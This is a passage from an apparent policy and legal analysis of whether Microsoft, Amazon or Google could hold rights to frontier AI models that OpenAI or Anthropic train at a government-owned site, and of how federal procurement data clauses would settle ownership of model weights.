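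The Google decision is more informative, but it does not rule out a license. The authority was deciding whether Google's partnership amounted to a merger, and a company can hold a broad license to a model without having any influence over the developer's policy. Google's largest commitments also came after the decision, and its rights may have grown with them.

### How Claude reaches cloud customers

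Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and Google does so through Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A business with an account at either company can use Claude without a separate Anthropic account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest of the payment to Anthropic.

When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic is also a party to the sale. Anthropic says in the registration statement that it will "establish direct contractual relationships" with customers and pay each cloud company a fee (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). The cloud company therefore acts more like a sales agent than a wholesaler that resells a product on its own terms. An agency that bought Claude through Bedrock could have a contract with Anthropic as well as an account with Amazon.

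Sales through cloud companies made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. They brought in about $7.8 billion of the half-year's $16.29 billion. Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favor their own models over Claude.

The cloud companies' fee may have risen. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) includes a Reuters estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Anthropic's sales through their clouds in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic paid its sales partners $2.7 billion more than it had a year earlier. That increase alone equals more than a third of its cloud revenue, but the payments also went to partners other than the cloud companies, so the cloud companies' share could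 be much lower than a third.

Given these figures, withdrawing Claude from the cloud platforms would be expensive for Anthropic. A government that wanted exclusive use of an existing Claude model would be asking Anthropic to give up much of its income from that model, even if no partner had a legal right to object.

### Who holds the weights

A cloud company generally holds a working copy of the model it sells. According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, a developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see customers' requests to the model. This also means that Anthropic does not run the machines where Amazon keeps this copy of Claude. Google also offers Claude as a managed service in its own cloud, so it presumably holds a copy in a similar way.

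Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report on Amazon's November 2024 investment in Anthropic, says that Amazon's cloud customers would get early access to fine-tuning Claude on their own data. Amazon's systems must therefore be able to produce altered versions of the model. But Anthropic offered this service for customers, and nothing in the offer let Amazon adapt Claude for itself.

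Amazon's and Google's machines also hold versions of Claude that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's tensor processing units, as well as on chips from Nvidia and AMD. Amazon has also built a data center campus called Rainier for training and running Claude models. A new model's weights may therefore be stored in a partner's data center for months before Anthropic releases the model, if it ever does.

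### Why hosting is not a license to copy or adapt

A cloud company that hosts a model needs some permission to copy the weights, because running the model requires loading them into memory. But the owner can limit that permission to one purpose, just as a publisher can hire a firm to print a novel without letting it publish its own edition. A cloud company with permission to serve Claude to customers would need further permission to put Claude's weights into its own products, retrain them, or train a new model on Claude's answers.

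Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology cover some of these further uses. For example, the October 2025 terms let Microsoft use the technology to build its own models. If Amazon's rights cover only hosting and sales, using Claude to build its own models would break its contract, and Anthropic could sue to stop it.

Whether a company holds a license to a model or only hosts it determines which rights a government would have to remove. A license holder may keep using a model even when the developer objects, while a host with no such right would have to stop serving the model and delete its copy once its permission ended. That permission might not end immediately, since distribution contracts often let a seller keep serving existing customers for some time after termination.

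A copy of a model matters even without a license to use it. To exclude others, the government would need Amazon and Google to delete every copy they held, including backups, and someone would have to check that they had. Their engineers may also have learned about Claude's design while making it run well on their chips, and that knowledge can't be deleted. Confidentiality agreements might stop the engineers from using it, but they are hard to enforce when the same company is developing its own models.

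### No published license, but missing contracts

No known publication by Anthropic, Amazon or Google describes either cloud company as having a license like Microsoft's. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies are its "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", but did not call them licensees. As customers, Amazon and Google may use Claude in their own work and products, but they could do so under much the same terms as any other business.

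The risk warnings in the registration statement are also evidence against a broad license. A right for Amazon or Google to build competing models from Claude's weights would threaten Anthropic's business far more than their knowledge of its prices. Investors could sue Anthropic for hiding such a right, so its lawyers would have had strong reasons to disclose it. They would have had less reason to mention a narrower right, such as permission to modify Claude's code so that it runs faster on a partner's chips.

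The distribution contracts would settle the question, but they do not appear among the October exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits and sorts them as follows:

- five charter and bylaw documents;
- a sample stock certificate, the investors' rights agreement and five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom;
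- 14 other contracts, which cover matters such as executives' severance, office leases, bank credit, a chip lease and the votes of two charities;
- six other documents, including the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' company.

These groups account for 32 of the 33 exhibits. The list doesn't identify the remaining one, which may be something routine, such as a legal opinion. None of the 32 is a contract for hosting or selling Claude, and none is a main cloud services contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Asianet Newsable's account of a November amendment doesn't mention either kind of contract, though it is mostly about who owns the stock.

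Anthropic may have left its cloud contracts out of the exhibits because it considers them ordinary business contracts. A company has to file such a contract only if it depends heavily on it, for example because a single partner sells most of its products. Three cloud companies share the 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue that comes through them, so Anthropic could argue that no single contract meets that test. A broad license to its core technology would be harder to describe as ordinary business, so the absence of such a license from the exhibits is some evidence that Anthropic has not granted one.

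Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. The missing details include:

- the price of each block of chips;
- the revenue targets behind Google's funding;
- the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding;
- several of the prices at which notes convert into stock.

Securities rules let a company redact only information that it keeps confidential and that is not material, so Anthropic could not properly have redacted a major license. A redaction also leaves the surrounding clause visible, so readers can see that Google's money depends on revenue, though not how much revenue. Readers cannot see any of the terms of an unpublished distribution contract, which could include exclusivity, early access to new models or a right to continue after termination.

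### Microsoft's smaller role

Microsoft also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity through Azure and resells Claude to Azure's customers. It agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, and a year later it joined the private sale of stock that ran alongside the public offering. Anthropic owes Microsoft a minimum sum for the computing capacity, but this is much smaller than the minimums it owes Amazon and Google.

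Anthropic's prospectus listed Amazon and Google's parent company as its only significant shareholders. It did not name investors who held less than 5 percent and were not selling shares, so Microsoft's stake is probably below 5 percent. That stake may also be in Class N stock, since Anthropic created that class mainly for business partners.

Azure has not yet visibly changed Anthropic's reliance on cloud sales. Amazon and Google brought in 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft together brought in 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Azure may still sell little access to Claude, or it may have won customers who would otherwise have bought through Amazon or Google.

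A government that chose Anthropic to avoid Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models would still have to deal with Microsoft. But nothing public suggests that Microsoft has the right to do more with Claude than sell it to Azure customers and use it in its own business.

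## Would a partner's license reach a model trained at a government-owned site?

Microsoft's license would probably cover a model that OpenAI trained at a government site if OpenAI or one of its subsidiaries owned the model. If the government owned the model from the start and OpenAI kept no right to license it to others, Microsoft would probably have no claim to the model as a whole, though it might still have rights in whatever OpenAI contributed. Amazon and Google have a weaker claim to a model that Anthropic trained at such a site, because no known license gives them rights like Microsoft's.

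A license is permission from someone who has the right to give it, so it covers what the licensor owns or controls, wherever the computers are. Even if the government owned the building and every chip in it, Microsoft's license would still cover an OpenAI model stored there. The site matters indirectly, because a company works there under a government contract, which may decide who owns what the company makes.

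### Five tests

Technology licenses usually have to settle five issues that would affect a government lab. The published terms between Microsoft and OpenAI settle only some of them, so much of what follows is inferred from how such contracts normally work.

The license's reach depends first on who signed it. A contract binds the companies that are parties to it, and a subsidiary is legally a separate company from its parent. If a license bound only the parent, OpenAI could move its best researchers into a new subsidiary, and Microsoft would have no right to anything they made there. Companies that pay for licenses guard against this by having the license bind the licensor's affiliates, which usually means any company that controls the licensor, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Control often means more than half the votes. A clause that would bind a wholly owned subsidiary might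 therefore not bind a lab operator in which OpenAI held 40 percent and a university held 60 percent.

The license also has to cover future technology if the partner wants a model that hasn't been trained yet. A license that covers everything the licensor develops over a period of years can include such a model, but one that lists particular existing models does not.

The company also has to own or control the new model. In licensing contracts, "control" usually means the power to grant a license without breaking a promise to someone else. A company can control technology it doesn't own, for example if the owner lets it grant sublicenses. It can also build technology without controlling it, as a contractor does when the customer takes ownership of the work.

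The fourth test is whether, and how closely, the new model derives from licensed weights or code. If the operator starts from Model A's weights and keeps training, Model B contains an altered copy of them. If it trains a fresh network on Model A's answers, Model B contains none of Model A's weights but has learned to imitate it. If it uses only Model A's training code, Model B neither contains Model A's weights nor has learned to imitate its answers. Courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process, not a person, sets the numbers. A partner's claim to Model B based on this derivation would therefore depend mostly on what the contract says about improvements, because a license to one model doesn't include its successors unless the contract says so.

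A license can permit someone to use a model without obliging anyone to hand it over. Microsoft could have full rights to use Model B without having a copy. For a government that mainly wants to keep a model out of circulation, this might be enough for years. But it would depend on secrecy, and if a copy ever reached Microsoft, no term in the license would let the government stop Microsoft from running it.

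### Models A and B under the public Microsoft–OpenAI terms

Suppose the AI company in the earlier example is OpenAI. Its subsidiary brings Model A to the site in January 2028 and finishes Model B there in mid-2030.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the license bind the company that holds the model? | Yes, because the parent made it and still sells it | Probably, if the license binds affiliates |
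| Does it cover technology that did not exist when the companies signed? | Yes, through 2032 | Yes, through 2032 |
| Does OpenAI own or control the model? | Yes | Depends on the government's contract |
| Does the model derive from licensed weights or code? | Makes no difference, because the license covers Model A directly | Yes, if the operator started from Model A's weights; arguable if it used only Model A's answers |
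| Must OpenAI deliver a copy? | Not published, but Microsoft would normally have one, because OpenAI's products ship first on Azure | Not published, and Microsoft would have no copy unless someone sent one |

Microsoft has a license to Model A because it is an OpenAI model, and bringing it onto a government site doesn't change that. The license covers the model rather than any particular copy, so Microsoft couldn't demand access to the government's machines and wouldn't need it. The government could get its own permission from OpenAI because Microsoft's license is now non-exclusive. But at least before 2033, the government couldn't use its contract with OpenAI to stop Microsoft from running Model A.

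Model B is harder, and both companies would have something to argue.

Microsoft could first argue that its license covers such a model because OpenAI announced few exclusions. In October 2025 OpenAI named consumer hardware as an exclusion and did not mention work for governments. The two companies had plainly discussed national security customers, because they agreed that OpenAI could give those customers API access on any cloud. But that concession only affected where OpenAI could provide the service. If OpenAI had also won an exemption for models built under government contracts, it would have had good reason to announce it at the same time. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a summary of a few bullet points can leave out an exemption.

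The history of the AGI clause also supports Microsoft's position. Microsoft negotiated for years under terms that let OpenAI's board cut off its access by declaring AGI, and in October it got a license that included models made after AGI. After working to remove that risk, it would be unlikely to accept a license that OpenAI could escape by training its best model in a subsidiary with someone else's money. This is also the best reason to think the license binds affiliates, although neither announcement mentions them.

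If Model B started from Model A's weights, Microsoft could also argue that Model B is an improved version of a model it already had a right to use, and that further training by OpenAI does not end that right.

OpenAI and the government could answer that Microsoft's license covers "OpenAI IP", as OpenAI put it in April 2026, and that if the government owned Model B, the model wouldn't be OpenAI's IP even though OpenAI had built it as a contractor. Companies already fine-tune OpenAI's models on their private data. The resulting models also descend from OpenAI's, but it would be surprising if Microsoft could use them for itself just because OpenAI's systems had produced them. The government's case would be stronger than an ordinary customer's, since it would have paid for the whole training run.

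OpenAI might also invoke the "safety guardrails" that the October terms attached to models made after AGI. If Model B could design weapons or break into well-defended networks, OpenAI might argue that an appropriate guardrail would be to withhold it from Microsoft. But guardrails on use sound more like conditions on a right than a reason to deny it, and nobody outside the companies knows what they require.

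Whether Microsoft's license reaches Model B depends mostly on who owns the model. If OpenAI's subsidiary owned it and the government had only a license, even a very broad one, Microsoft would have the better argument. The government would have the better argument if it owned Model B from the day the model existed and OpenAI kept no power to license it. The government's procurement clauses would determine which case applied. A later transfer of ownership would be riskier for the government, because Microsoft's license might already have attached to the model.

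In a middle outcome, the government would own what is new in Model B and OpenAI would still own what it brought. Microsoft would keep its rights in OpenAI's contribution, such as Model A's weights and the code to run them, but these rights would not let it run Model B. They would mostly cover things Microsoft already had, so this outcome might suit a government well.

Microsoft could lose its claim to Model B and still have a claim against OpenAI. Suppose their contract bars OpenAI from putting new models beyond Microsoft's reach. OpenAI would breach that contract by agreeing to let the government own Model B, and it might owe Microsoft a great deal of money. But the government would keep the model, and Microsoft would still have no right to use it. OpenAI might refuse to sign the government's contract for fear of owing Microsoft that money.

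OpenAI's filing to go public may clarify some of this before any such lab could open. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, OpenAI confidentially filed a draft registration statement in May 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said it will not go public before 2027. The company must publish the statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If the published version includes the Microsoft contract, the definitions of "affiliate" and "OpenAI IP" would be the first things to check.

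### A model that never leaves the site

The October terms listed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of research IP, and Microsoft's right to research IP ended sooner than its right to other models. If Model B ran only inside the government site, it might count as research IP.

The answer depends on whose internal use the phrase means. The definition is about the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models, so "internal" most naturally means internal to OpenAI, as with a model that OpenAI's researchers use to write training code and that OpenAI never sells. A government analyst who uses Model B works for a customer, so for OpenAI this is external deployment, even if the analyst's building has no internet connection. On this reading, Model B would be an ordinary model under the license.

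There is some case for the other reading, that Model B is research IP. If only the operator's own staff used Model B, to run experiments and train the next model, then a company in OpenAI's corporate family would be using it internally for research. That use would also fit the words "research only." So the same weights might count as research IP while the operator was experimenting with them and stop counting once analysts at three agencies had accounts. The word "intended" adds to the uncertainty, because the companies might disagree about whose intention counts and when.

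Microsoft's claim to Model B would be stronger if the government used the model more widely. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have rights to Model B for about two and a half years if it counted as an ordinary model, but perhaps for only six months if it counted as research IP. If training ran late and the operator finished Model B in March 2031, Microsoft's research rights would have ended before the model existed. But if the government then gave the model to analysts, Microsoft might have a right to it for 21 months.

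The published license would not cover a model finished after 2032 unless the companies extended it, as they did in 2025. Few governments that wanted a frontier model would wait that long to avoid the license.

A finding of AGI could end the research rights even sooner, if that condition survived the April amendment. The panel of experts might verify AGI in 2029, for example, before the site had produced anything. If Model B were the AGI, OpenAI would have a reason to declare it, but the panel could hardly verify this without examining a model on a secret government network. Nothing in the October announcement suggests that the companies considered this problem.

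If the April amendment removed the separate research terms, the general license would probably cover a purely internal Model B, because the phrase "models and products" is broad enough to include it.

### Training from scratch, or with hired staff

Suppose OpenAI's subsidiary is still the operator but trains Model B from scratch on data the government supplies. Model B would contain none of Model A's weights, so Microsoft could no longer argue that it was a modified Model A, but could still argue that it was a new OpenAI model. As before, Microsoft would have a claim on Model B if OpenAI owned it and probably none if the government did. Microsoft would have no returned improvements to claim as long as the work stayed at the site.

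A model trained from scratch can also depend on earlier models, because AI companies use existing models to filter training data, write code and grade a new model's answers. To show that Model B was developed without Model A, an operator would have to exclude Model A from all of this work and keep records good enough to prove it. The team would lose the use of some of its best tools, and would win only one of the two arguments about the license.

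A site that hired OpenAI's researchers instead of OpenAI itself would be in a much better position, because neither OpenAI nor its subsidiary would operate it. The researchers would work for the government or an unrelated contractor, neither of which signed Microsoft's license or is an affiliate of a company that did. Microsoft would normally have no claim on the model, and again no improvements would be returned.

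The difficulty is the knowledge that researchers bring with them. People may generally take their skills to a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and in AI training the two can be hard to tell apart. If a researcher has seen forty training runs fail, her sense of which settings are likely to make a run fail is mostly skill. But the exact settings of OpenAI's last successful run are a secret, even if she remembers them and never copied a file. If the new team rebuilt OpenAI's training methods from memory, OpenAI might have a claim over them, and the contractor might have to defend itself in court. Microsoft probably would not have a claim, because a non-exclusive right to use someone's methods doesn't normally include a right to stop others from using them.

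The answer also depends on the researchers' employment terms. If OpenAI lent its researchers to the site for two years and kept paying them, their contracts would probably still assign their inventions to OpenAI. OpenAI would then own those inventions, and Microsoft's license might cover them, even though the government had not hired the company. Researchers who resigned first would avoid this, but the government would have to persuade them to give up an OpenAI salary and unvested stock.

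### Improvements that go back to the company

Most AI companies would want to keep something from their work at a government lab. OpenAI might agree to let the government own Model B but ask for permission to use what it had learned in its commercial models. This would be the easiest way for Microsoft to benefit, because it wouldn't have to prove that its license covers models trained at a government-owned site.

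Suppose that in 2029 the operator discovers a way to train models with half the computing power, and the parent uses the method to train Model C, which it sells to the public. Model C is an OpenAI model, so Microsoft's license covers it through 2032, and Microsoft benefits from the discovery through the finished weights. Microsoft would have no claim to Model B, because a license to one model doesn't extend to another trained with the same method.

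Microsoft's right to the method itself would depend on the kind of improvement and when it arrives. The October terms left inference code outside research IP, so if the operator sent back faster inference code in 2031, Microsoft's license would probably cover it, provided OpenAI owned the code or could license it. A better method for choosing training data looks more like research IP, and Microsoft's right to research IP would have ended in 2030 if the October terms still applied. Microsoft would still have access to any model that OpenAI trained with that method before the end of 2032.

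The parent could also train Model C on Model B's answers. Microsoft would still have no claim to Model B, but it would have a license to a model that had learned much of what Model B could do. To keep Model B's abilities exclusive, a government would have to forbid the company to use Model B's answers, or anything the staff learned from them, in commercial work. The ban on using what the staff learned would be very hard to enforce once they went back to the parent.

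### A government that only receives a copy

The government might take a copy of Model A and run it on its own machines, without training anything at the site. Microsoft would keep its existing license to Model A but gain nothing new, because the site would produce no new model and send back no improvements.

If government employees then retrained their copy on secret files, the retrained version would derive from a model that Microsoft had a license to. But OpenAI would not have made the new version and might have no right to it, in which case Microsoft couldn't get rights to it through OpenAI. That could change if the government's license from OpenAI required it to give improvements back to OpenAI, as some software licenses do. Microsoft might then have a claim to the improvements, and perhaps to the retrained model if OpenAI was entitled to that too.

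Something similar has already happened at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on the lab's Venado supercomputer. The o-series models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Los Alamos said at the time that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons labs.

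By 28 August Venado was running o3, a later model in the series. Venado had 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which each combine a general processor with an AI processor, and was the nineteenth-fastest supercomputer in the world, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The lab planned to use it for work including research on how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons labs, announced the launch the same day (NNSA, 2025).

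None of these announcements describes how OpenAI delivered the model. But a model can't run on a machine's chips unless its weights are in that machine's memory, and a classified network would normally keep Venado from sending requests to OpenAI's servers. So OpenAI almost certainly installed a copy of o3's weights on Venado, which goes well beyond API access.

Microsoft's role in this deployment is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft would deploy the model together. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked Microsoft for a partnership that helped make the work possible and called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. The lab's August statement names Nvidia and OpenAI as partners but not Microsoft.

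One explanation is that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, because Microsoft's license was still exclusive at the time and putting an OpenAI model on a machine outside Azure might have breached it. Another, which could also be true, is that Microsoft supplied engineers or software, since it had years of experience running OpenAI's models in its own data centers. Or OpenAI may only have been extending a courtesy to its largest investor. If Microsoft did give consent, Venado would show that it was willing to do so for a government site, but the public statements don't establish this.

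The Venado deployment shows that an AI company can put a leading model on a classified government machine it doesn't operate. OpenAI put its model on Venado at Los Alamos, which Triad National Security, an unrelated contractor, runs for the government. Microsoft's exclusive license didn't prevent the deployment, whatever the contract required.

The o3 arrangement shows much less about ownership. OpenAI had trained o3 elsewhere and was selling it to the public, so o3 was a Model A in this report's terms. The announcements don't mention any transfer of title to the government, which apparently couldn't stop OpenAI or Microsoft from using the model. They also don't specify whether the labs could retrain o3, give it to a new contractor or keep it if OpenAI ended the agreement. OpenAI expected to make a "careful and selective review of use cases" and to have researchers with security clearances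 advise on safety. If the contract let OpenAI veto uses, the government couldn't freely use even the copy on its own machine.

Those cleared researchers could also teach the labs how o3 behaves and learn where it fails on hard physics problems. They couldn't take the secret material home, but they might well remember that the model was bad at a certain kind of calculation and fix that in the next version. Microsoft would then benefit through its license to that version, but would still have no claim to anything at Los Alamos.

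### The same tests for Anthropic

If Anthropic ran the site, its partners would have much less basis for claiming rights to the model. Amazon's best argument would rest on the 2023 announcement of its first investment in Anthropic, which described a long-term commitment to give Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers access to future generations of Anthropic's models through Bedrock.

But this is a promise about what Amazon's customers can buy, not a general license for Amazon to use Anthropic's technology, and the contract behind it may be narrower than the announcement. If Anthropic went on releasing commercial Claude models while its subsidiary trained Model B for the government, Amazon would be getting the future generations that Anthropic had promised. Amazon would have a better complaint if Anthropic moved its best people to the site and released nothing new for two years, because it could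 then say that Model B was the next generation of Claude and that Anthropic was withholding it. Even so, the natural remedy would be money from Anthropic, and I doubt that a promise to sell access would give Amazon a right to Model B's weights.

It isn't clear which of Anthropic's companies this promise binds. A distribution contract might bind only the parent, or every company the parent controls. Anthropic divided its contracts between companies in its deal with the chip company Broadcom, where, according to Rijo, a subsidiary leases the equipment and Anthropic itself signed the agreement for the notes that cover the rent. The question matters less than it does for OpenAI, because a right to sell Claude would be a weak claim on a government model whichever company the contract bound.

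Government ownership would help here too, since Anthropic couldn't offer a model on Bedrock that it had no right to sell. If Anthropic owned Model B, Amazon and Google would still need a contract term obliging Anthropic to put the model on their platforms. If the model descended from Claude, that would give them no obvious extra claim, because permission to host one version doesn't normally include a right to the next. Amazon needs a copy of each model it runs on Bedrock, so its contract presumably provides for delivery of those, but it would be odd if the contract also required delivery of a model that Anthropic wasn't offering there.

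Training Model B from scratch would therefore change little for Anthropic's partners, and they would have no apparent claim if the government only received a copy of Claude. If Anthropic used improvements from the site in its commercial models, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could sell the better Claude for as long as their distribution contracts allowed. They would gain customers from the site's work but would have no known right to the methods or to Model B.

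Hiring Anthropic's researchers directly would again avoid most partner claims, and Anthropic's plans for its stock are unlikely to keep anyone from joining a government lab. In its October filing, Anthropic said that after completing its public offering it would authorize Class E, a class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. According to Rijo, a holder would lose the stock on going to work for a competitor. But the stock would carry votes on only a few matters and have no economic rights, and a lab that sold nothing might not count as a competitor.

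## What rights would the government's own contract give it, and whose rights come first?

An ordinary federal research contract would let the government use Model B for any purpose, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from licensing the model to Microsoft. A standard Energy Department lab contract would come closer to exclusive public control, because the government would own the data and software that the operator first produced under the contract. Neither contract could undo a license that OpenAI had already granted. Microsoft's rights in Model A would therefore come before the government's, and any rights Microsoft has in Model B might too.

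### The general data clause and its rewrite

Civilian agencies put the Federal Acquisition Regulation's (FAR) general data clause, 52.227-14, in most contracts that produce data. But under the rewritten rules, which the Department of Energy's *Part 27* (2026) reproduces, contracting officers leave that clause out of contracts to manage or operate a government-owned research facility, and each agency may write its own instead. An agency that had never run such a lab would probably still start from the general clause.

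The rewrite kept the clause's number and its 2014 wording. The GSA, which buys for much of the civilian government, lists one provision and three clauses that the rewrite removed, including one licensing commercial software. Although the Defense Department has its own rules on data and software, it adopted the new text on 1 February 2026 through its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*.

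On 18 September 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed a larger change, which would replace much of the civilian system with one modeled on the Defense Department's, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. One new clause, 52.227-26, would base the government's default rights on who paid for the development. Another, 52.227-27, would cover technical data for commercial products and largely copy an existing Defense Department clause. Comments closed on 19 October, and the council gave no date for a final rule.

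The Energy Department's lab clauses (the 970.5227 series) are in the department's own regulation, so a rewrite of the FAR doesn't renumber them.

### Why unlimited rights are not exclusive

The FAR's *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014) gives the government unlimited rights in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, but it also allows the contractor to "use, release to others, reproduce, distribute, or publish" the same data. If this clause governed the site, OpenAI's subsidiary could send Model B's weights to its parent, and the parent could license them to Microsoft, without the government's permission.

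The contractor loses that freedom only if a law forbids the release, the data came to it with restrictive markings, or the contract expressly provides otherwise. The last exception is the most useful to a government that wants exclusivity, because it can write a ban on release into the contract before signing.

Copyright gives the government a little more leverage. The contractor needs written permission to claim copyright in anything except scientific and technical articles. Contracting officers generally grant permission when copyright would help the work spread, but they have grounds to refuse if the government mainly wants the data for internal use, or if limiting its distribution is in the national interest. Both grounds would fit Model B. A refusal would keep the operator from claiming copyright against people who copied the model, but it wouldn't stop the operator from using the model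 or giving it to others.

### Clauses that would give the government ownership

The Energy Department's basic data clause for its labs, 970.5227-1, gives the government ownership of the technical data and computer software that the operator first produces. The government can inspect these at any reasonable time and order the operator to deliver them. This is much stronger than unlimited rights. Once the operator has met its delivery obligations, however, it may use the data for its "private purposes", subject to the contract's security and other terms. OpenAI could argue that selling access to Model B, or licensing it to Microsoft, is a private purpose.

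A second version, 970.5227-2, is for labs whose mission includes transferring technology to industry. It lets the operator seek permission to claim copyright in software from the lab and to license that software commercially. A government that wanted exclusive control would choose 970.5227-1 and delete the right of private use.

The FAR also has a clause for "special works", 52.227-17, which comes closer to what such a government would need. Under it, the contractor may not use, release or reproduce the data it first produces, or authorize anyone else to do so, without the contracting officer's written permission. The government can also direct the contractor to assign it the copyright. If this clause covered Model B, OpenAI would need that written permission to use the model itself or to let Microsoft use it.

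Agencies mostly use the special works clause for works such as films, surveys and official histories. The Department of Energy text also lists mission-sensitive software, and it allows the clause when there is a specific need to limit distribution. But the clause fits research less well than other work. One of its examples, data whose early release could harm an agency's later purchases, excludes the results of research and development. The rules on special works also don't apply to software the contractor developed at private expense, so the clause wouldn't cover Model A. An agency could avoid arguing about whether the clause fits by copying the ban into its own lab clause.

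The Defense Department's software clause, which had the number 252.227-7014 before that department overhauled its own rules, bases the government's rights on funding:

- If the government paid for all of the development, it gets unlimited rights.
- If the contractor paid for all of it, the government gets restricted rights, which cover little more than running and adapting its own copy.
- If both paid, the government gets "government purpose rights". It can use the software and share it for government work but not for commercial use, normally for five years, after which its rights become unlimited.

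Even unlimited rights leave ownership with the company. An archived page by DISA, a defense agency that runs military networks, explains that contractors generally keep the copyright in noncommercial software and technical data. To get ownership, the Defense Department would need something like its own special works terms, which the DFARS's *Part 227* covers separately. (DFARS is the department's supplement to the FAR.)

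A test based on funding would lead to a dispute over Model B if the operator started from Model A's weights. The government would say that it paid for the whole training run at the site. OpenAI would answer that most of Model B's abilities came from Model A, which OpenAI had paid for, so the funding was mixed. Civilian agencies could face the same argument if the council adopts its September proposal.

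### What the government would get in Model A

Under the general clause, a contractor can withhold software it developed at private expense and deliver "form, fit, and function data" instead. For software, this data describes what the program does and what it needs to run, but excludes source code and algorithms. If the contract did not require delivery of Model A, the government might therefore own every chip at the site but be entitled only to a description of the model.

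Optional versions of the clause do require delivery, but they limit how the government may use the software. The government may run restricted software on the computers for which it acquired the software, keep backups and adapt it. Any part of an adapted version that incorporates the original carries the same restrictions. If the operator made Model B by training Model A's weights further, OpenAI could argue that Model B incorporates Model A and is therefore restricted too. The government could let a support contractor use the model, but it might need OpenAI's permission to give the model to a new operator that wanted to train a successor.

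The government also doesn't get unlimited rights to "minor modifications" of private software, but nobody has defined that term for AI models. A few hours of fine-tuning to make Model A follow an agency's formatting rules would probably count. Two and a half years of work that produced a much more capable model almost certainly wouldn't, even if both versions had the same number of weights in the same arrangement.

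The Energy Department's lab clause gives the government broader rights, since the operator grants the government a license to use restricted software that the operator specifically used in the work. But this license is also nonexclusive, and the operator can negotiate exceptions.

The government's rights would also depend on how the operator labeled Model A. If the operator delivered it without a restrictive marking, the general clause would treat it as delivered with unlimited rights, and the operator would have six months to ask permission to correct the mistake. A clerical error could therefore give the government the right to share Model A with another contractor, though it wouldn't affect Microsoft's license.

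### Are weights software, data or neither?

The FAR clause's definitions don't mention model weights, but weights are almost certainly "data", which the clause defines as recorded information in any form. Software and databases are both kinds of data, so the government would get unlimited rights in Model B's weights whether they counted as software or as a database, provided the operator first produced them under the contract.

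The category matters more for Model A. The clause defines computer software as instructions, rules, routines or statements that cause a computer to perform an operation, together with material such as algorithms and formulas that would enable someone to produce the program. It defines a computer database as a collection of recorded information that a computer stores, processes and operates on. Weights fit the database definition better, because they are numbers on which the instructions in the model's code operate. OpenAI could argue that the code does almost nothing useful without the weights, and that the weights determine the model's behavior much as a program's rules would.

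If Model A's weights were restricted software, the government could adapt them, but mainly for particular computers. If they were a database of trade secrets, they would be "limited rights data", which the government could reproduce and use without that limit. It could not use them for manufacture, and could disclose them outside the government only for purposes listed in the contract. Either category could make it hard to bring in a new operator. The contract should therefore name the weights, the training code and the intermediate copies saved during training, and specify the government's rights in each.

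The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, told agencies to address ownership and intellectual property in their contracts and to avoid depending on one vendor, but it didn't make the government the owner of models that vendors build for it. It also told agencies to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. That term would help the government if the operator trained Model B on secret files, because OpenAI couldn't sell the model without breaching its contract. But the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and a model at a secret lab would probably be part of one.

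Other guidance is less helpful to an agency that wants the weights. In a July 2025 order on ideological bias in government AI, President Trump told the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring companies to disclose weights. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a clause for AI purchases that would give the government ownership of its data and the custom work done for it, but let vendors keep their underlying models. Model B might count as custom work, but the proposal covered agencies buying commercial AI, so a government-operated lab would need its own terms.

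### Who owns the inventions

Patents matter less than weights, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them. But an operator might well patent a faster training method or a new network design.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 (35 U.S.C. 200–212) lets small businesses and nonprofits keep title to inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a nonexclusive license to use each invention or have others use it on its behalf. Presidential policy since 1983 has extended much the same treatment to large companies, except where another law prevents it. COGR, an association of research universities, contrasts this limited license with the government's much broader rights in data. Under Bayh-Dole, the government can also "march in" and require the owner to license an invention to others, usually because the owner isn't putting it to use. That power adds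 users, so it wouldn't help keep Microsoft out.

Section 202(a) of the act has exceptions under which an agency can restrict or remove the contractor's right to title:

- The contractor has no US place of business or is under a foreign government's control.
- The agency finds exceptional circumstances, in which keeping title from the contractor would better serve the act's goals.
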